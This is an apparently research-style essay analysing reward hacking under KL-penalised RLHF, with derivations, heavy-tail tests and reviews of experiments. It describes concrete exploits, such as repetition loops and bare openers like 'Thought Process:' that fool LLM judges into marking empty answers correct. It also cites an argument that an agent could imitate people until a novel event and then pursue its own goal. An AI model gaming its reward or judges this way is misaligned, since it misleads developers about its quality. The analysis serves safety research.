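A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which modelled optimization as conditioning on high reward, meaning that only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that real training differs from this, but they conclude that anyone who plans to generate proposals and evaluate them needs light-tailed evaluation errors, a reason why training on feedback will differ importantly from conditioning, or a reason why dependence between error and quality will help. One commenter objected that this wrongly treats conditioning as the default. A respondent argued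 that training uses only the sum of true utility and error, so the inductive biases of gradient descent, which lead it to some solutions and not others, favour true utility only if developers engineer them to. The respondent also cited experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where performance rose and then fell at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under conditioning, and concluded that the null hypothesis should be that training does about as well as conditioning.

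This is a reasonable starting point, but one set of experiments cannot show that conditioning and reinforcement learning would agree on extremely rare outputs. Conditioning on a high enough threshold always finds the highest-scoring outputs, however rare, but reinforcement learning in those experiments could learn only from outputs the policy sampled.

Another commenter noted a difference between selecting cases and causing them. For example, people might rate research partly by where it comes from, which an AI cannot control. Similarly, if we keep only the highest-scoring pairs of prompt and response, we will partly select prompts on which the reward model tends to give high scores, but a policy chooses only the response. During training, the policy therefore encounters an adversarial prompt only if it is among the training prompts. After release, however, users can write any prompt.

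### How the reachable set changes

Which outputs are reachable depends on the training setup as well as on the reward model. A smaller β or a higher divergence target brings rarer outputs within the budget, and a longer run samples rarer outputs. The exploit that appears once in a billion responses has a 1% chance of turning up in a run of ten million, but it would appear about ten times on average in a run of ten billion, even if the policy never moved from π0.

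Outputs that were far out of reach at the start can become reachable as the policy changes during training. Suppose an exploit requires four unusual choices, each of which the base policy makes independently in one of every thousand responses, so the full exploit has a probability of one in a trillion. If only the complete combination raises the score, a run of ten million responses has about a one in 100,000 chance of finding it. But if each choice raises the score a little by itself, training can make the first choice common, after which about one in a thousand responses will combine it with the second. Each step would need only thousands of samples, because the policy never has to make more than one rare choice at a time. A policy that always writes the full exploit has a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from the base policy on either path, so the path affects whether training samples the exploit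 but not whether it fits within the KL budget.

Updates also affect responses that the policy never sampled. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so reinforcing one output raises the probability of similar ones. If training rewards a response that repeats a phrase three times, responses that repeat it ten times may become more likely. Counting only the responses that the base policy would have sampled therefore understates the range that training can reach.

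Repeated training can weaken the ratio cap in a similar way. If developers cap the ratio at 100 and then start a new round that measures it from the trained policy, the second round allows another factor of 100. After five rounds, an output could be 10^10 times more likely than under the original base policy. The cap of 100 holds over the whole process only if every round measures the ratio from the original policy.

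The policy's capability also matters. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the chance that a main system exploits its helper depends partly on the main system's ability, including the computation it has available to develop an exploit. The review also predicts that exploits are more likely when the main system has situational awareness, meaning roughly that it understands what it is and how people are training it, and less likely when its optimization has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects a network's internal workings.

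A reward model could thus work well while training a weak policy and fail with a stronger one, even though it still gives the same outputs the same scores. Samples from π0 measure the reward model's errors at the start of training. To apply the reachable view later, developers would have to sample again from the current policy, and even those samples might not include what the policy will write after further updates.

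## How unlikely an exploit can be and still change the optimal policy

An exploit that is very unlikely under the base policy can still change the optimal policy if its score is high enough. The formula for the optimal policy determines how high the score has to be. Kwa and colleagues do not work this out, so the derivation below starts from that formula and does not come from a paper.

### The score that offsets a given rarity

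Ordinary responses vary in score, so a policy can raise its reward without an exploit by writing more of the ones that score well. An exploit has to beat this alternative to dominate the optimal policy. If all ordinary responses had the same score, any exploit would dominate once β was small enough.

Suppose the scores of the base policy's ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An exploit scores g above their average, and its probability under the base policy is e^(−L), so it costs L nats. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(U/β). If we measure scores from the ordinary average, this multiplies the total weight of the ordinary responses by exp(σ²/(2β²)), which is the standard result for the average of the exponential of a normal variable. The exploit's weight becomes exp(g/β − L). The exploit therefore makes up more than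 half of what the optimal policy writes when

g/β − L > σ²/(2β²)

When β is large, the left side is negative and the exploit is negligible. As β falls, the left side grows in proportion to 1/β, but the right side grows in proportion to 1/β². The left side can overtake the right only if g is large enough, and solving the quadratic gives the condition

g/σ > √(2L)

If the condition holds, the exploit takes over when β falls below

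(g + √(g² − 2Lσ²)) / (2L)

A policy that writes only ordinary responses needs at least g²/(2σ²) nats of KL divergence to raise its average score by g. The exploit gives the same gain with L nats, so it can dominate only if L < g²/(2σ²).

An exploit with g = 20, σ = 1 and L = 30 easily meets the condition, which requires a score of only 7.7 standard deviations. Reaching an average score of 20 with ordinary responses would take 200 nats of KL divergence. The optimal policy writes the exploit more than half the time once β falls below about 0.64. It writes the exploit once in about 36,000 responses at β = 1, about 1% of the time at β = 0.76, and about 99% of the time at β = 0.55.

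Developers would have little warning before this happens. At β = 0.64, the optimal policy over ordinary responses alone is only about 1.2 nats from the base policy. The exploit's base probability is about 1 in 10^13, so a sample of 16,000 responses from the base policy would have about a one in 700 million chance of including it. Once the exploit dominates the optimal policy, the divergence is nearly 30 nats, because the policy almost always produces a response that the base policy almost never does.

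Holding the divergence at a target does not remove the exploit either. With a target of 10 nats, the optimal policy would write the exploit about a third of the time and score about 7.6 on average, compared with about 4.5 if only ordinary responses were available.

This analysis describes the optimal policy, but a training run has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it. For example, best-of-n selection with eight responses produces a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats, the same as the ordinary part of the optimal policy at the takeover point, but it returns the exploit less than once in a trillion attempts.

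A high-scoring exploit is harmless if it fails this condition. An exploit with L = 30 and g = 7 would not dominate at any β, because the policy can get the same gain from ordinary responses by moving 24.5 nats. An exploit with the same L and g = 8 would meet the condition, but it would take over only when β fell to about 0.17, after the policy had moved about 18 nats by improving its ordinary responses.

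The normal assumption also gives a second crossing point, at a β of about 0.026 in the example, below which ordinary responses would regain the majority. This happens because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so it implies that some ordinary responses score 38 standard deviations above average. Real responses have limited length, and even the best of them would almost certainly score far lower.

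L is the negative log-probability of a whole set of outputs under the base policy. If the base policy could write a million variants of an exploit, each with a negative log-probability of 30 nats, L for the set would be only about 16.2 nats, and the required score would fall from 7.7 to 5.7 standard deviations. Each ordinary response may also be extremely unlikely, and ordinary responses are common only as a group, so the probability of one exploit string should not be compared with that of one ordinary response.

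An exploit can dominate the optimal policy without a higher average score than ordinary responses if its scores vary more. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and a group of bad responses has probability e^(-L) under the reference policy and the same average score as ordinary ones, but a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. As β falls, the bad group's weight grows as exp(4/(2β²)) and the ordinary responses' weight grows as exp(1/(2β²)), so the bad group eventually outweighs them for any L. With L = 30, this happens at β of about 0.22, when the ordinary part of the policy has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference.

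In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for best-of-n selection. They assume normal errors whose spread depends on the response's true utility. As n grows, the utility of the selected response approaches the level where the errors vary most, which can be worse than picking a response at random. They confirmed this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. In one setting where best-of-n eventually got worse with more candidates, the simulated reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so rank accuracy was a poor guide to its failure among the highest-scoring responses.

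### When the whole tail is heavy

A single exploit does not make a tail heavy, because the definition concerns ever higher levels of error. The same comparison of cost and score still gives the general condition. Write C(x) for the cost of an error above x:

C(x) = −ln P(X > x)

In logarithms, a tail is heavy if ax − C(x) goes to infinity for every a > 0. This happens exactly when C(x)/x goes to zero, meaning that C(x) grows more slowly than linearly in the error x.

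The table shows this for four tails. The third has the form exp(−x^θ) that Zhang and colleagues use, with θ = 0.5.

| Tail of the error | Nats to exceed 10 | Nats to exceed 100 | C(x)/x as x grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 53 | 5,006 | goes to infinity |
| Exponential, exp(−x) | 10 | 100 | stays at 1 |
| exp(−√x) | 3.2 | 10 | goes to zero |
| Power law, 1/x³ | 6.9 | 13.8 | goes to zero |

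In the training objective, one more point of error adds one point to the proxy reward, and the KL penalty subtracts β times the extra nats needed to reach it. A higher error therefore improves the objective when the next point takes fewer than 1/β nats. With a standard normal error, the next point takes about x nats at level x, so the gain stops at about 1/β. With an exponential error, every point takes one nat, so the policy gains nothing from more extreme errors when β is above 1 and gains without limit when β is below 1. With a heavy-tailed error, the number of nats needed for the next point eventually falls below 1/β for every β.

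A sequence of exploits could produce a heavy tail even if ordinary errors were normal. Suppose exploits scoring 20, 40, 80 and 160 have negative log-probabilities of 30, 35, 40 and 45 nats. The ratio of nats to points falls from 1.5 to about 0.3, and if that pattern continued, the tail would be heavy. If the score and negative log-probability of some gibberish both grow in proportion to its length, the ratio stays constant and the tail is like an exponential one. Gibberish that adds 10 nats and half a point per token would become worthwhile only at β below about 0.05.

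Gui and colleagues use "log-likelihood price" to mean how much the log-likelihood of an error falls with each additional point of error, in the limit of large errors. In their model, true utility has an upper bound, the error is independent of it, and someone picks the highest-scoring of n responses. If this drop grows without bound, as it does for normal errors, the utility of the chosen response approaches the best possible value as n grows. If it settles at a positive constant, utility levels off between the average and the best. If it falls to zero, extreme scores carry almost no information about quality, and utility returns to the average.

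Their simulations also show that a heavy tail can go undetected even with hundreds of candidates. A Student's t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed because its tail falls like 1/x^30. When errors followed this distribution, utility did not decline with up to 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, utility declined within 512 candidates in every case. They prove more generally that a change confined to the top fraction δ of scores is almost undetectable until the number of candidates n is around 1/δ, so testing a finite number of candidates cannot rule out a decline at larger numbers.

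Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the standard deviation of true utility was twice that of the error, and varied the number of candidates, n, from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, utility kept rising. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose and then fell, with the decline starting at an n of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. Someone who tried only ten candidates would have seen nothing wrong, even though the errors were heavy-tailed by construction.

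### What the sampled rewards looked like

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They drew 30,000 strings of 1,024 uniformly random tokens and plotted each model's scores. (Their text once names Llama 7B-chat as a scorer instead of Starling, but the plot shows Starling's scores.) They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

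They looked at each set of scores in up to four ways. A histogram shows the overall shape. A normal probability plot puts the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution, so normal scores lie on a straight line. An exponential probability plot compares the upper half of the scores with an exponential distribution in the same way. On this plot, the slope of a heavy-tailed sample would keep increasing, while a light-tailed sample can bend downwards. The Hill estimator should settle at a stable value if the upper tail is a power law.

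| Scores | Histogram | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia model, random strings | roughly normal | approximately straight | not reported | not reported |
| Starling, random strings | one peak, slight right skew | heavier than normal | could be light or heavy, one outlier | about 0.20 at higher values, unstable at lower ones |
| Starling, Llama's outputs | left skew | approximately straight | bends downwards, so light | does not stabilize |

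The shape of the Starling reward model's score distribution depended on the inputs. On random strings, the upper tail was longer, and Kwa and colleagues called the result ambiguous. On Llama's outputs, the lower tail was longer, and they found no evidence of a heavy upper tail.

The comparison does not show which feature of the inputs changed the shape. The random strings were less coherent than Llama's outputs but also at least 7.7 times as long, and length alone might produce more extreme scores. Llama's outputs also each began with five random tokens instead of a user's question, unlike those in an ordinary training run.

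The Hill estimate of 0.20 for random strings is hard to interpret. If it is the reciprocal of the power law's exponent, as is usual, it would correspond to a heavy tail like 1/x^5. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless considered their plot consistent with a light tail, and a light tail can produce such values. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the estimate is about 0.21 at a threshold of 4, which about 2% of the values exceed. It falls to about 0.11 at a threshold of 8, which about ten of 30,000 values would exceed. With so few values, it is difficult to tell a slowly falling estimate from a constant one.

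The estimator also depends on the zero point of the scores, because it uses ratios between them. Adding 10 to every score has no effect on training, since it changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, but it would considerably lower the Hill estimate of a finite sample. The same reward model could therefore look more or less heavy-tailed depending on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

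*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the Hill estimator to estimate the tail separately for each prompt, then uses the result to decide how strongly to trust the highest-scoring response. In its experiments on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, this outperformed methods that applied the same level of trust or caution to every prompt. Estimating each prompt separately avoids mixing easy and hard prompts in one distribution, but the estimate still comes from a sample of responses, so it can't reveal an exploit outside that sample.

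Kwa and colleagues measured the reward U, although their theorem concerns the error X. They argue that a light-tailed reward is a strong sign of light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would go undetected only if an equally heavy-tailed true utility cancelled it, which they consider unusual. This is plausible for the range they sampled. But the sampled reward could also look light-tailed without any cancellation if all the extreme errors lie on outputs outside the sample.

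The main limit of the samples is again their depth, which is about 10 nats for 16,000 responses. The exploit in the worked example is 30 nats deep, so it would not change the histogram, either probability plot or the Hill estimate.

Gui and colleagues used larger sets of responses per prompt, and their results on real reward models are similarly reassuring within a limited range. Across several kinds of task, correctness rarely declined among the highest-scoring responses. But their sets contained 32 or 256 responses per prompt, which reaches only 3.5 or 5.5 nats. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the fraction of scores above each level, using only incorrect responses. The slope of this plot estimates how much rarer responses become with each additional unit of error. This plot suits the question better than a histogram of all scores, because it separates high scores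 caused by error from deserved ones.

### The gradient search

To look beyond the samples, Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token strings with high scores. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find text that makes chat models ignore their safety training. The method uses the network's gradients to choose promising token replacements. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens, with three candidate replacements per position. The search took about eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor, and the sampling and its plots took about five more.

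The highest-scoring string, the one from the previous section, scored 2.24 and cost about 1,340 nats under the chat model. The divergence of 13.35 nats for a policy that writes it 1% of the time comes from an approximation. If a policy writes a string a fraction α of the time, and α is much larger than the string's base probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

α · ln(α/q)

With α = 0.01, this is 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70), or 13.35 nats.

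Kwa and colleagues report that average reward increases by 0.02571, but the scores printed beside that figure give an increase of 0.01905. The reported increase matches 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), so the chat model's average score was probably −0.3329, with the minus sign omitted by mistake. If so, the string scored about 2.57 points above the chat model's average, instead of 1.90. The KL calculation in the same sentence has a similar sign error, since it subtracts 1,339.70 where it should subtract −1,339.70, although its result is correct.

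Both figures are far too small. With L = 1,340, an exploit needs to score √2,680, or about 52, standard deviations above the average to dominate at some β. Kwa and colleagues do not give the standard deviation of Starling's scores in the text. For 2.57 points to be enough, the standard deviation would have to be less than 0.05, so that about 95% of ordinary scores fell within a band 0.2 points wide. If the standard deviation were 1, a response scoring 2.57 points above average could dominate only if L were less than about 3.3 nats, so the base policy would already write it more than once in 27 responses.

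So this string is harmless under a KL penalty, which agrees with the conclusion of Kwa and colleagues.

The search may not show that Starling has no damaging exploits, because the string it found is almost as unlikely as one chosen at random. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so any particular string of 133 uniformly random tokens has a probability of e^(−1,380). Under any language model with this vocabulary, the average negative log-probability of such strings is at least 1,380 nats. The string from the search had a negative log-probability of 1,340 nats, or about 10.1 nats per token instead of 10.4. This is not surprising, because the search used only the reward model's score and ignored how likely the text was. It therefore ended among the strings that need the highest scores to change the optimal policy.

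The required score is much lower for more likely text. A 133-token exploit with an average surprisal of one nat per token would need to score 16 standard deviations above average, and one with 0.2 nats per token would need about 7. The search did not cover such exploits, so its result gives no direct information about them.

A thousand steps of local search, with three candidates at each position, is weak evidence that 2.24 is the highest score Starling gives to any of the more than 10^500 possible 133-token strings. Kwa and colleagues call for stronger optimization methods, and later attacks on other reward models have found much higher scores. If 2.24 were the maximum, it would also limit the scores of likelier strings, and few exploits could meet the condition, however likely or unlikely they were.

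*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which came out before the full experiments, gave an early summary of tests on two reward models, one with about half a billion parameters and one with about seven billion. It reported that the maximum values were below 100 and described this as consistent with light tails. A maximum below 100 is weak evidence of light tails on its own. If ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 1, an exploit that scored 99 above average could require up to 4,900 nats of KL divergence and still dominate the optimal policy at some β. That is more than three times as many nats as the string from the gradient search requires.

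### Searching for score and likelihood together

A more informative search would look for outputs that score highly and are not too unlikely. The formula for the optimal policy supplies the right way to combine the two. Since π*(y) is proportional to π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β), the response that the optimal policy is most likely to write is the one that maximizes

U(y) + β · ln π0(y)

If we measure scores from the ordinary average and again assume that ordinary scores are normal, a single string makes up more than half of the optimal policy's output when this quantity exceeds σ²/(2β). In the worked example with β = 0.5, the threshold is 1. The exploit exceeds it, at 20 − 15 = 5, but the string from the gradient search gives about −667.

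The nearest published method is a decoding procedure in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025). They use it to find responses that a reward model scores wrongly, and then retrain the model on them. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a policy that tends to write bad answers because it was trained on a preference dataset with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. At each step they take the k most likely next tokens and choose the one that maximizes the reward of the partial response plus α times the token's log-probability. This is the objective above applied one token at a time, with α in the role of β.

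A response that is likely under a policy trained to write bad answers may be very unlikely under the base policy, and RLHF penalizes departures from the base policy. They also used a weaker test of success than the condition derived here, counting a bad response as a reward model failure if it scored higher than the good response it was paired with, even by a fraction of a point.

For bad responses, the method did about as well as simpler ones that made random changes or asked a language model to vary particular features. It was clearly better at finding good responses with low scores. So the experiment shows that fluent text can produce ranking errors, but not how large those errors become at a given probability under the base policy. Computing each response's log-probability under the base policy and plotting it against the score would take little extra work.

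Choosing tokens one at a time creates another limitation. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the reward of an unfinished response imperfectly predicts the reward of the finished one. If an exploit works only when complete, the decoder would get no signal toward it until the last token.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents a sampling method that looks further ahead. It keeps many partial responses at once, uses learned functions to estimate how promising each one is, then drops the poor ones and copies the good ones. The method is designed to sample from a language model's distribution after reweighting by some function of the whole response. If that function is exp(U/β), the target distribution is exactly the optimal policy. The paper shows that the method can find undesirable outputs of a pretrained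 model, which is not the same as measuring a reward model's exploits.

The method also gives bounds on ln Z, where Z is the sum that normalizes the optimal policy, and these bounds could be used to test for exploits. If ordinary scores are normally distributed and there are no exploits, ln Z is σ²/(2β²). In the worked example at β = 0.5, that is 2, but the exploit raises the true value to about 10. An estimate near 10 would be clear evidence that something outside the ordinary distribution contributes most of the weight. An estimate near 2 would be weaker evidence that there are no exploits, because a sampler that never found the exploit would produce a similar estimate.

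Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is itself a joint search for text that scores highly and is not too unlikely. Zhang and colleagues used it, with β = 1, to train a small language model to attack an open reward model. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the reward kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Penalizing Rényi divergence instead reduced both effects.

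This is some evidence that the KL penalty on an exploit can be too small to rule it out, but the setup differs from ordinary RLHF. The attacking model's token numbers went into a reward model with a different vocabulary without conversion to text, and the reward model did not receive the prompt. A sequence that was ordinary text to the attacking model could therefore reach the reward model as a jumble of unrelated tokens. The KL penalty depended on how unusual the sequence was for the attacking model, so it could be very small even when the reward model received gibberish. In ordinary RLHF both models process the same text, so the experiment does not establish how large the KL penalty would be for a policy that produced such gibberish.

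## Exploits that are rare but easy for the policy to produce

The string that Kwa and colleagues found by gradient search would take about 1,340 nats of KL divergence to produce reliably, because nearly every one of its 133 tokens was unlikely under the base policy. A response can look just as odd to a human reader but need far less KL divergence if it takes one unlikely step and then follows a pattern that the base policy predicts well. A sample of 16,000 ordinary responses would usually contain no responses of this kind, yet a policy could produce them often within a modest KL budget.

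### Loops

A language model tends to fall into loops when it always outputs the most likely next token. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this by giving a 750-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia text, sentences repeated 100 times and recording the probability it gave to each token in each copy. With just one earlier copy in the context, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. As the copies accumulated, the average probability kept rising and then settled near a ceiling. This held for sentences from books and Wikipedia and for strings of random tokens, although the probability rose faster for sentences that were more likely to begin with.

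Larger models behave the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and repeating a sentence ten times clearly raised its probability in every model. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often the word "purple" was inserted into conversations where it had not occurred, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

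Most of a loop's surprisal (its negative log-probability under the policy) comes from starting it. Take a response that consists of one ten-token sentence written 50 times. The first copy can be any sentence, so it adds nothing to the surprisal of loops as a group. Repeated consecutive sentences make up about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, so for a base policy that matched this rate, starting to repeat would have a surprisal of −ln 0.0002, or 8.5 nats. Suppose the policy then gives each token a probability of 0.8 in the next copy, 0.95 in the one after, and 0.99 from then on. These three values are illustrative and follow only the general shape of the measured curves.

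| Part of the response | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| First repeat | 8.5 |
| Second repeat, 10 tokens at 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Third repeat, 10 tokens at 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 46 further repeats, 10 tokens each at 0.99 | 4.6 |
| Total for 500 tokens | 15.9 |

A loop of 100 copies would have a negative log-probability of 20.9 nats, only 5 more than the 50-copy loop. A 500-token string with the gradient-search string's rate of 10.1 nats per token would have about 5,000. A sample of 16,000 responses would have about a 0.2% chance of containing the 50-copy loop. To dominate the optimal policy at some β, that loop would need to score 5.6 standard deviations above the average response, while the gradient-search string would need to score 52 above.

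The true negative log-probability of a copy could be higher than such a calculation suggests. Xu and colleagues report the average probability of the tokens in a copy, but the negative log-probability depends on the average logarithm, which a single unlikely token can dominate. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01, the average probability is 0.892. Ten tokens at 0.892 would have a total negative log-probability of 1.1 nats, but the actual total is 4.7 nats.

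*Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that random sampling also breaks loops that would continue if the model always chose the most likely token. A reinforcement learning policy samples its responses at random, so it will seldom write a long loop unless training has already made loops more likely.

A loop also has to score well, and there is little evidence on whether loops do. Xu and colleagues measured probabilities but not rewards. Lambert lists repeated text among the outputs of over-optimized policies, which suggests that some reward models have rated it highly enough for training to reinforce it. Other reward models may rate it low, since human raters dislike repetition, and a loop that scored only three standard deviations above average would never dominate at this KL divergence.

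### Stock phrases that a judge accepts

The evidence is much better for very short answers. Many developers now train models on questions that have a reference answer. Another language model compares the response with the reference and outputs YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in this setup that they discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply.

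The trained policy then answered 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

To see how common the weakness was, they tried ten such responses on about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others were openers such as "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rate averaged over the ten responses and five benchmarks, and the highest rate for any single response on any one benchmark.

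| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges were current in mid-2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones. How often a judge accepts an empty answer also depends on the question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark and on none of the questions in a general one.

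Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges, Qwen2.5-72B judged 94.3% of the responses correctly, close to o1's 95.7%. Such tests contain mostly real attempts at an answer, but the problem arises on responses that hardly anyone would submit. Within the Qwen family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy with resistance to empty answers, and the rate of accepting them rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

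Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on an open-ended benchmark. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the overall average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%.

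Their repair was to add training data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged examples, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it NO. They checked that none of the ten test answers appeared in the new data. The judge they trained on the enlarged set, Master-RM-7B, accepted the test answers almost none of the time and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. But most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same model on those examples alone, had already cut the average acceptance rate for the test answers from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra 20,000 examples cut it to 0.1%, and their main benefit was to lower the worst case.

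A repaired judge may still accept phrases nobody has tried. Zhao, Liu and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for text close in meaning to the known openers. One result, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched without a starting phrase, following the judge's own predictions of how a response would begin for up to seven tokens. Sets of sequences found this way had false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with 54–72% for the ten known answers.

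*AdvJudge-Zero* contrasts these sequences with gradient-found strings, which it argues a real policy would never sample. Those strings have a perplexity between a million and a hundred million. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so they average about 14 to 18 nats per token. The paper's own sequences are likely continuations for the judge, but the judge is a different model from the policy. Each sequence also has to be the whole response, and a policy that often begins with "Let's solve this problem step by step." usually keeps writing after it.

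Zhao, Liu and colleagues do not report how many nats of KL divergence a policy needs to produce the openers, but because the reward takes only two values, we can estimate how common they would be under the optimal policy. Suppose that on some question the base policy answers correctly with probability p and writes a bare opener with probability q. If the judge accepts both, each gets a reward of 1, and the optimal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β) before normalization, so the ratio of openers to correct answers stays at q/p however small β becomes. If q were 1 in 20,000, openers would make up less than 1% of the optimal policy's responses on any question that the base policy gets right more than 0.5% of the time.

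The trained policy wrote openers almost everywhere, so unless bare openers were already common under the base policy, the run had moved far from the optimal policy. This is probably because the same opener earns a reward on almost every question, so each update that reinforces it on one question helps on all the others, while a correct answer has to be different each time. The cost criterion is therefore an incomplete guide, since it can rule out an exploit that training still adopts.

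### What an imitator cannot rule out

Openers and loops are easy for the policy to produce because of particular tendencies of language models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that easily produced exploits should also arise for a more general reason. A base policy imitates people, and an imitator that accounts for its uncertainty has to give some probability to behaviour those people would never show.

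The argument depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Training on human text makes the divergence from the people to the imitator small, and the penalty in reinforcement learning limits the divergence from the trained policy to the imitator. Neither limits the divergence from the trained policy to the people. Suppose the people never take some action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand cases but otherwise matches them. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence to the imitator, but its divergence to the people is infinite.

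The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method of prediction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2^(−n), so simple hypotheses start out as the more probable ones. The imitator, written ξ, first watches trusted people act and then predicts what they would do next. An agent pursues some utility function U, which may differ from what its designers want, and its KL budget covers its whole lifetime. Let K(·) stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose an event E occurs for the first time after a history h, and let v be any value below the highest that an agent could expect from there. Then some policy achieves more than v with a divergence from the imitator of less than

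d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits

where d is a constant and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The last term covers a number that tells the program when its search for a good policy can stop. (The theorem as printed divides the sum by log 2, while the proof implies multiplying by ln 2 to get nats. The printed bound is true but looser.)

The proof constructs a rival for every hypothesis about the people. The rival makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then predicts that the people will switch to maximizing U. It needs only Δ extra bits of code, for U, E, the stopping number and a few instructions, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict that data equally well. After E, the imitator therefore assigns at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its probability to near-optimal pursuit of U, and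 a policy that behaves this way diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits.

The bound does not depend on how long the agent acts afterwards or on how the trusted people would behave. An agent could copy the imitator using almost none of its budget, wait for some simple event that has never happened before, and only then spend the rest. More training data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

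It is less clear that the bound is small in nats. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But if a program for these took 500 characters of eight bits each, the bound would be about 2,800 nats, twice the KL divergence needed for the gradient-search string. The theorem shows that the bound stays fixed as the agent's lifetime and the harm it can do grow, but a fixed bound of thousands of nats would still exceed the KL divergence allowed in any ordinary RLHF run. The theorem also concerns an uncomputable method of prediction, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work.

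### A teacher that stops talking

The experiment in the same paper measures how easily a real language model can carry out a simple exploit. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model without chat training, served as the base policy and also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, the agent's reward was a small classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

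Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as in standard RLHF. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that strategy also kept the agent from learning anything. They switched to a policy network that cannot exceed a set KL budget for the episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to collect much less reward.

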